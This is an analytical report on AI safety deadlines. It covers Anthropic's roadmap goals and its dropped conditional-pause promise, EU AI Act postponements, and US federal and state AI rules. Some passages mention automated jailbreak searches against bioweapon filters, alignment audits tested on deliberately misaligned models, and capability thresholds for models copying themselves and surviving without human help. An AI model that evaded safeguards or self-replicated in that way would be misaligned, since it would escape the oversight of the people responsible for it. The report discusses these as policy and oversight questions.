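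The high-security prototype is a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme precautions, such as isolated networks. The first phase was an inventory of the parts needed and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed it by 138 days so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

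In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security controls. That is a shortfall if the goal covered the overall project, which included those controls. If the goal covered only the first phase, which required just the inventory and estimates, Anthropic did more than it had promised, but four and a half months after the original date.

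For a time, the roadmap listed the new date as 15 September. On 29 July, Anthropic corrected it to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. The log entry from 5 May also lists 30 September, which supports that explanation. Without the log, the correction would have looked like a second extension.

The output-verification project guards against an attacker who secretly alters a model after training. Anthropic had promised a prototype for "provably" tracing each output to a particular set of model weights. It built one that runs on its live systems and checks where outputs come from, but stopped calling the technique provable because it thought other methods could also give high assurance. If proof was essential to the goal, this was only a partial success.

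The policy proposals are easier to check because they are public. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes, among other things, that developers test their models for four categories of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. The company logged the goal as complete a week after the target date, but the date on the document suggests it was ready in time.

The goal for automated search of jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its safeguards, had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all the bounty hunters together. It compared its system with the best human submission on eight questions, against three generations of its filters for biological weapons. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties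 had taken weeks or months.

The test was somewhat narrower than the goal, which also covered chemical weapons. Beating the best submission on each question is also not quite the same as outdoing everything the participants found together. But Anthropic had set the standard in advance and finished 87 days early.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic's constitution is a public document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic had promised to keep the document up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour. It had also promised to test those assessments thoroughly, probably by trying them on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

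In July Anthropic changed the first part and described the change as a clarification. The 90-day deadline for publishing the new text had run from a relevant internal update. It now ran from the deployment of a model trained on that text, which could be much later.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It said it had kept the constitution up to date and that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, had become an important part of its assessments. But it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed.

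Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, but the shortfall in testing is harder to excuse, and Anthropic did not explain it. In February, Anthropic said it was highly confident about the parts of the assessment work that did not involve interpretability and only moderately confident about the interpretability work, which seems to have gone better.

Anthropic said it needed more time to consider which alignment goals are effective. It still plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant deployment, but alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own.

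### The five pending goals

| Goal | Target | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Publish a plan for how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyber attacks on some products |
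| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why it decided not to |
| General security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements |

On 19 October Anthropic added two areas to the security list, the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, without extending the deadline. By 24 November it had logged no further changes to these goals.

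The three goals from February are large engineering projects, probably harder than most of the seven goals Anthropic has closed. The goal for the framework on pace should be easy to meet, because Anthropic can either publish the framework or explain why it hasn't.

Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But it set calendar dates for the goals and did not promise to finish them sooner if AI systems gain that ability early. It still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place, but it no longer has a date for them.

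### Who decides that a goal is achieved

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They compare this to a student "grading its own homework". Anthropic's assessments can also be hard to interpret. It wrote of the output-verification prototype that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves unclear whether it met the goal mostly or completely.

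Anthropic's employees can check whether it met its goals more easily than the public can. All full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can read the roadmap without redactions. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published an update on a goal, but would not assess whether the prototype worked.

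Risk Reports get more outside scrutiny than the roadmap. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions. No outsider has published a comparable review of the roadmap's results.

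Self-grading can still produce unwelcome findings. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers in its first report. Outsiders could not easily have discovered this oversight or the shortfall in alignment testing. Anthropic reported both, but they can't tell what else it may have missed or left out.

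### How the count changes

Anthropic's archive lists six of the seven closed goals as completed or fulfilled. The success rate is 100 per cent if the retired goal is left out and 86 per cent if it counts as a miss. If the moved goal also counts as a miss, the rate falls to five out of seven, or 71 per cent.

The lowest of these figures is the best measure of whether Anthropic did what it had promised by the original date. Even that figure is raised by the two easy goals from April, without which Anthropic met three out of five. It also counts the moved goal and the retired one the same way, although Anthropic announced the move before the deadline and eventually did the work.

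There are only seven goals, so changing the verdict on one moves the rate by 14 percentage points. The sample also overrepresents short tasks, because the goals with the longest timetables are mostly still open. Anthropic appears to finish most modest projects on time, but it is too early to tell how it handles large ones.

### The case for ambitious but achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his own views, he argues that public goals work mainly by changing what happens inside a company. Once everybody knows leadership has publicly backed a goal, anyone who endangers it meets resistance and may have to justify themselves to senior managers. Missing the goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and affects performance reviews.

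Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's work on preventing jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply on live products, and other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the old policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

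Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security work, but also to concentrate on a few prominent measures, perhaps neglecting many small improvements. He thinks the requirements for more advanced models were worse, because the company had no realistic way to meet them in time. Staff lost the urgency they had felt about the earlier goals and felt pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous enough to trigger the requirements, although he doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions.

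He concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, where someone trying for a personal best will go faster than someone trying to set a world record. In preparing the roadmap, Anthropic asked the people each goal depended on whether they thought it was doable, and considered when it might regret setting it. Consulting those people may also reduce the optimism behind the planning fallacy.

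The jailbreak example doesn't fully support the new approach. Under the old policy, a lack of safeguards could have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model, whereas missing a roadmap goal mainly causes embarrassment. Karnofsky accepts that the incentive is weaker, but thinks most of the old policy's effect came from shared attention to the goal. He thinks more realistic goals may make up for the weaker incentive, though he doesn't claim to know that they will.

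The record so far is compatible with his view. Anthropic met most of its dates even though the only penalty for missing them was embarrassment, and it finished the automated jailbreak search early. But it might have done the same work without public dates, particularly where it already had a technical plan. Its decision on data retention shows that it sometimes considers internal pressure sufficient.

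### The critics' reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's essay that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can change it at any time. He compared the old policy to the promise of a website that says it will never share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. He said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed his warnings that the company would change the hardest requirements before it had to meet them.

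Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka had criticised, replied that he had been describing the policy's text and that the text had been clear. Karnofsky disputed that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it had taken a year of difficult work.

That defence is weaker for the roadmap. Anthropic moved the prototype's date and retired the constitution goal through short entries in an online log. But it had said from the start that the goals could change, and Anthropic (2026) announced them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, so the same accusation, that it presented them as binding, would be unfair.

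In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advised readers to treat the new policy as a plan, not a set of commitments. He argued that because Anthropic can change the contents, everything depends on whether people trust the company. In a companion post, he wrote that walking back even a soft promise has bad consequences for a company, which fits Karnofsky's claim that embarrassment matters. But those consequences are milder if the company has told everyone in advance to expect changes.

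By August, Mowshowitz had admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was wrong to be sceptical of the new system's Risk Reports, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. He still thought companies changed their safety rules too easily. If a model technically crossed a danger threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He thought a company should sometimes keep a rule it has come to consider mistaken, even when doing so puts it at a real disadvantage.

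The critics are right that the roadmap does little to stop a company that has decided to change course. Karnofsky's argument is about a company that wants to reach its goals but struggles to organise the work, and a public date may help such a company. The prototype's delay illustrates both points. Anthropic postponed the work with a single log entry, but the goal stayed on a public list, and the company finished it by the second date.

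### Other laboratories

No other leading AI company appears to publish a comparable list of dated safety goals and their results. Williams and Freund hoped that the other companies with safety frameworks would adopt roadmaps too. OpenAI set a four-year research goal and Google DeepMind set a target of early 2025, but neither company kept a running public record of its deadlines, any changes to them, and whether it met them.

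This makes Anthropic look worse in one respect than companies that publish no dates, because they have no deadlines to miss. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its roadmap goals. Outsiders could then find out before the deadline that a project was short of resources, which nobody could do with the computing power OpenAI promised its safety team.

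## AI laws and executive orders that take effect by stages

Anthropic moved the date of its security prototype with one entry in an online log. The European Union had to pass a new law to move dates in its AI Act, and that took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. A company's promised document never appears if nobody there acts, but a law starts to apply on the date in its text unless legislators change it, whether or not anyone is ready. A law that begins on time may therefore show only that nobody managed to stop it, and companies may still not comply.

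### The European timetable

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legislators staggered the start of these duties over the three years from August 2024.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

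| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Same | Began on time |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | Began on time |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same | Began on time |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Moved, then began on the new date |
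| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Moved before it fell due |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Moved before it fell due |
| High-risk systems built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Moved before it fell due |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people | None | 2 December 2026 | New duty, began on time |

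### Why the rules for general-purpose models kept their date

The general-purpose rules came under pressure first. In the summer of 2025, European business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both those rules and the high-risk ones. The Commission turned them down, but their complaint was reasonable. The Lexington Institute's *EU Rebuffs Its Leading Companies; Pushes Ahead with Stringent AI Act* points out that the Commission had by then missed its 2 May 2025 deadline for issuing a code of practice, which is voluntary guidance on how to comply with the general-purpose rules.

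On 4 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a delay. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," he told reporters, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). Thirteen independent experts delivered the final code on 10 July, the law firm King & Spalding (2025) reported. It was 69 days late, so developers had 23 days to study it before the duties began on 2 August as scheduled.

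Regnier explained that the deadlines were set in a legal text, as quoted in TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. This did constrain the Commission, which can propose a change to the Act but can't make one alone. On 4 July, only 29 days remained before the next deadline. Parliament and the Council would have had to pass an amendment in about an eighth of the time they later needed for the amendment on high-risk systems.

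Companies also faced little penalty at first for missing the August date. The Commission could not enforce the general-purpose rules until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for models already on sale. A developer that ignored the rules in the autumn of 2025 was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Euronews (2025) reported that Google and other companies were asking for a grace period to comply with the code, although the Act's delayed enforcement already gave them one in effect.

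The high-risk rules depended on many more people finishing their work than the general-purpose rules did. The general-purpose rules needed one group of experts to finish one code, and the Commission would enforce them itself. For the high-risk rules, European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards, which turn general duties, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can run. National governments were late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies and in approving the organisations that would inspect some of the systems. The Commission added to the delay by missing its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

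The high-risk rules also affect many more companies. Few companies develop large general-purpose models, but any business that sells or uses AI for hiring, lending, insurance or teaching may have to follow the high-risk rules. So more companies had a reason to complain about those rules, and many were small firms, which politicians of all parties like to help.

Lobbying probably mattered, but it can't explain the difference alone, because the business leaders asked for both delays and got only one. Lobbyists also failed to get all they wanted in 2026. The Commission proposed giving existing AI systems six extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked for another six. Legislators cut the period to four months. Industry was most successful where it could point out that standards did not exist.

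Regnier's statement turned out to be a poor guide to the high-risk dates. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that some national governments and the Commission's technology chief had spoken in favour of a delay before the general-purpose duties began. The Commission proposed a delay 138 days after Regnier ruled out a pause. He had described the law as it stood, so a proposal to change it didn't strictly contradict him. But a company that took his words as a promise about August 2026 would have prepared for a date that the Commission then tried to move.

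### A default that legislators feared

Without an amendment, the original high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026, probably before the standards were ready. In March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that included the delay, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council had already taken the same view. Parliament and the Council had the power to extend the deadline and preferred to use it, like the regulator that would rather grant an extension than impose a ban.

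The negotiators still came close to missing their own deadline. They met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) warned that companies might have to comply by August after all. According to the law publisher Conventus Law, the two sides disagreed about AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, not about whether to delay. Parliament wanted those laws to take over most of the AI Act's role for such products, while the existing text required companies to satisfy both.

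The two sides settled eight days after the failed session, with a compromise that removed only machinery from the Act's direct scope. As in the bargaining experiments, a breakdown well before the deadline poorly predicted how the talks would end. Fear that the rules would apply by default in August pushed negotiators to finish the postponement, but it put almost no pressure on companies to prepare.

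Support had weakened by the final vote on 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

### The event trigger that legislators removed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally proposed that the rules would take effect only after the Commission formally confirmed that enough support was available through standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Companies would then have had six months to prepare stand-alone systems and 12 months to prepare systems built into products. Even without that confirmation, the rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

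If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that the support was ready, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 April 2027, eight months before the long-stop date. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for those systems, because the long-stop date would have arrived first.

This design ties the duty to the standards that companies lacked, and it can bring the rules into force early. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, thought the link to standards necessary. Two telecoms associations wanted a longer wait, with a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates.

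Parliament and the Council also chose fixed dates, to remove the uncertainty that Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes. A company planning a product for the summer of 2027 would have had to guess what the Commission would decide. The Commission would have had to judge whether unfinished guidance was good enough while companies lobbied it to wait. Because industry experts help write the standards, the trigger could also have encouraged delay, although the long-stop dates would have limited any gain from it.

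Legislators made the start dates certain by adopting the Commission's proposed long-stop dates. Every company therefore received the longest delay proposed, and the rules can't start sooner even if the standards bodies finish early. But if the standards are missing again in late 2027, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, but that sentence sets no penalty for being late.

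### Whether the delay was justified

The strongest reason for the delay is that companies would have had to prove they met requirements that nobody had finished explaining. A firm could have spent heavily on a testing system, then had to rebuild it when the standard appeared. In some countries, there would have been no national authority to ask for advice. National authorities might also have interpreted the same vague duty differently. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the delay reasonable, according to Niestadt.

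The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses a modest €68 million to €204 million. Its largest estimated saving, almost €223 million, came from an unrelated change to the duty to train staff about AI. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Nobody therefore compared the savings with an official estimate of the harm the delay would do to people whom a faulty system might reject for a job or a loan.

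On 9 July 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged it not to postpone or reopen the Act (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). BEUC objected again after the proposal came out.

The 16-month delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them after that date. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change substantially. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they aren't modified.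 The original Act had a similar exemption for older systems, so when legislators moved the date, they also exempted systems launched in the extra 16 months. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the date and then avoid major changes, although AI products change so often that many will lose the exemption.

The delay also rewarded standards bodies and governments that had fallen behind with more time, while companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to. Those companies may be slower to prepare for December 2027. Cooley advised its clients not to stop their compliance work, which suggests that the firm thought some might.

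Legislators could have let the duties begin in August 2026 and postponed only the fines, as the original Act did for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to make a serious attempt to comply, and authorities could have learned from the results. This would have been harder to arrange for the high-risk rules, because some systems need an outside inspection before they can go on sale, and there were too few approved inspectors. But it might have worked for the many systems whose makers can check their own compliance.

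### What began in August and December 2026

Some other provisions due on 2 August kept their date despite the postponement. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reported two days beforehand that the labelling duties were about to begin. On 2 August, the Commission also gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI.

Two more duties began on 2 December 2026. The grace period for providers of older AI systems ended, so they now have to mark AI-generated content in a form that computers can detect. The ban on nudification apps also started, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fines as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to mark content, and €35 million or 7 per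 cent for breaking the ban, whichever is higher in each case.

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on schedule in all 27 member countries, including some that seemed unready to enforce it. A day later, on 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too little time to judge a ban, especially one aimed at websites whose owners may be hard to find, but there are signs of a longer problem. The AI Act required governments to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost 16 months after that deadline, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported.

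### Deadlines in two presidential orders

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, and President Trump has set AI deadlines through executive orders, which outsiders can't enforce in court. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to work against state AI laws that he considered too strict. Three of the tasks were due on 11 March 2026:

- The Federal Trade Commission had to issue guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI models, and on when it overrides state law.
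- The Commerce Department had to publish a review of state AI laws and pick out the "onerous" ones.
- The Commerce Department also had to set conditions under which states with certain AI laws could lose federal money for broadband.

By 24 April the agencies had not completed or announced any of the three tasks, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. The trade commission told Axios that its statement would come "very soon", and the Commerce Department did not reply. The agencies had only 90 days for the difficult work of finding new legal arguments that would survive a challenge in court. Missing the deadline only risks annoying the president, so an agency has reason to publish late if a weak argument might lose a lawsuit.

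The Commerce Department's missed deadline also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, which has to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would replace conflicting state rules. The commission's 90 days start only when Commerce has identified those state laws. There is no fixed final deadline, so the commission can't be late until Commerce has finished.

A second order, signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the threshold that determines which models are covered, but not the framework itself.

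The claim may well be true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials planned to go through the framework with companies the day after the announcement. But outsiders can't tell whether the framework was complete or only a rough outline, or therefore whether the White House met the deadline in substance. Officials could finish this task in private, whereas the tasks in the December order mostly produced public documents that opponents could attack. That difference alone could explain why the December order's deadlines slipped and the other set apparently held.

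### Colorado's moving date

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

Colorado's legislators couldn't agree on how to rewrite the state's AI law, so in a special session in August 2025 they moved the date it would take effect to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new date is 11 months after the original, and the new law drops some of the original duties altogether.

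The Colorado and EU laws both covered a wide range of ordinary businesses. Both legislatures came to doubt their own text and acted shortly before the rules would have begun. Colorado also faced federal pressure when Trump criticised its law by name in his December order. The order can't explain Colorado's first postponement, which came four months earlier.

### California's date and xAI's two frameworks

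California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A broader AI law in Texas took effect the same day.

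A date set in state law can still be postponed. In October 2025, California moved the effective date of a separate law on detecting AI-generated content from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 required much the same thing of xAI as a voluntary pledge that the company had kept 191 days late. This time, xAI's framework was dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. In it, the company states that the document complies with the act, and it uses the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

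The law may have made the difference, since xAI would have broken it by having no framework in January, whereas missing the voluntary date brought only bad press. But the January deadline was also easier to meet, because xAI only had to revise its August framework. The revised version kept the same two numerical limits for releasing a model and repeated that xAI planned to add more. xAI also had another reason to have a framework ready, because it had already agreed to follow the EU's code of practice.

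Meeting the date is also weak evidence of how well xAI protects anyone. The framework lists information that the company "may publish", which leaves it free to publish none, and the statement about compliance comes from xAI itself. The comparison does show that xAI could produce such a document on time when a law required one, but not how much of the improvement came from the law.

A better test would compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, including only developers that had no framework when SB 53 passed. If only the larger ones published one by January, the law would be the most likely cause. Even that result would be uncertain, because so few developers are near the threshold.

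### The dates in January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. It applies to large developers of advanced models and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these companies.

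Most of Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers won't need annual independent audits until 2028. No other state required such audits when the governor signed the law in July 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The New York date and the first Illinois date will probably hold. Both laws cover a few large companies, most of which already publish frameworks for California, and neither depends on a standards body finishing its work. As of December 2026, legislators also have very little time left to pass a postponement. The audit date is less certain. Auditors will need agreed methods for examining AI developers, and if those methods are late, developers will be able to use the argument for delay that worked in Brussels. Congress could also override the state laws before 2028, as Trump has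 asked.

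## Conditional pauses and dated calls for international limits

The new state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still decides what goes into it, including when it would stop work. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026 without ever having announced a pause under it.

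### How a conditional pause works

A company that promises a conditional pause tests its models for a dangerous ability and names the safeguard it must have before a model gains that ability. If the safeguard isn't ready by then, the company pauses until it meets a stated condition.

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its own models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts tried to get seriously dangerous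 help from it and failed.

Training can take months, so a company that tests only at the end may find that it has already built something it can't protect. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. Suppose the warning point is 100 units and danger starts at 600. In the worst case, the company tests at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396, which still leaves it time to stop.

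If a test raised the alarm and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training and study the result. Its next step depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests, update the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
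- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the model's files, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let its partners keep using existing models during one. These commitments made its promise to pause more believable because they reduced what the company would lose by pausing.

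### Where it can fail

A threshold has to be clear enough for people to agree when a model has crossed it. *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison by the think tank IAPS of company policies with government guidance, recommended that a government or industry body eventually define the thresholds. It also recommended separate thresholds for different dangers, such as biological and cyber misuse.

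Anthropic has found it difficult to define a capability threshold that it can test reliably. One of its later thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July, acknowledging that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

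The company that runs the tests is also the one that would have to stop, and it can reach a convenient answer without lying. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five, a company that repeats the test after every bad result and accepts the first good one has a 49 per cent chance of clearing the model within three attempts. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company decide that an alarm had been too cautious, although its board had to approve the resulting change.

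A company can also redefine the required safeguard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has said that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. But a standard does little to make a company pause if the company can change it a week before it applies.

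Even if a company does everything properly, its pause can achieve little because its rivals carry on. Anthropic allowed for this from the start, saying in 2023 that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

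GovAI researchers Williams and Freund trace how the second version of the policy widened this escape clause. Previously, the rival had to be a rogue state. The new version let Anthropic lower its safeguards, while pressing the American government to regulate, if any other developer had passed or would soon pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This clause appeared in a footnote, while the front of the May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. Someone who read only the summary could therefore miss that the commitment had an exception.

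### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argued that the overall danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to following them alone.

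A shared date or a modest penalty can help rivals who would all rather act together than not act at all, but Karnofsky doubts that the AI race is like this. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that a leading company is better placed to propose a general halt than one that has fallen behind.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause would come too early to persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work during such a period would have little evidence to show governments, and Karnofsky expects many people would dismiss it as alarmist.

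At the next levels, Anthropic would probably also have had to protect its models from hackers working for governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

These stakes explain the pressure that Karnofsky says staff felt to find a model harmless. The company had to enforce the penalty against itself, and the penalty was so harsh that it would rather not. Karnofsky wanted a system in which staff could report a high risk without shutting down the company.

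Anthropic could have kept the promise until a model forced the choice. Karnofsky considered this, but feared that if Anthropic abandoned the policy at the last moment, other companies would learn that companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

### The objections

Outside critics such as Oliver Habryka objected mainly that Anthropic had let people treat the promise as binding. Williams and Freund think the company lost trust by not correcting that impression. They worry more that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without the promised safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. Now Anthropic can say in a published report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, and they expect that to attract far less attention.

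They also valued the pause as a signal. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its model is dangerous is easier to believe than one that only says so, and its sacrifice might push governments to act. Karnofsky replies that this depends on the evidence and the politics at the time. He can imagine cases where Anthropic should pause alone, but he doesn't think anyone can define them reliably in advance.

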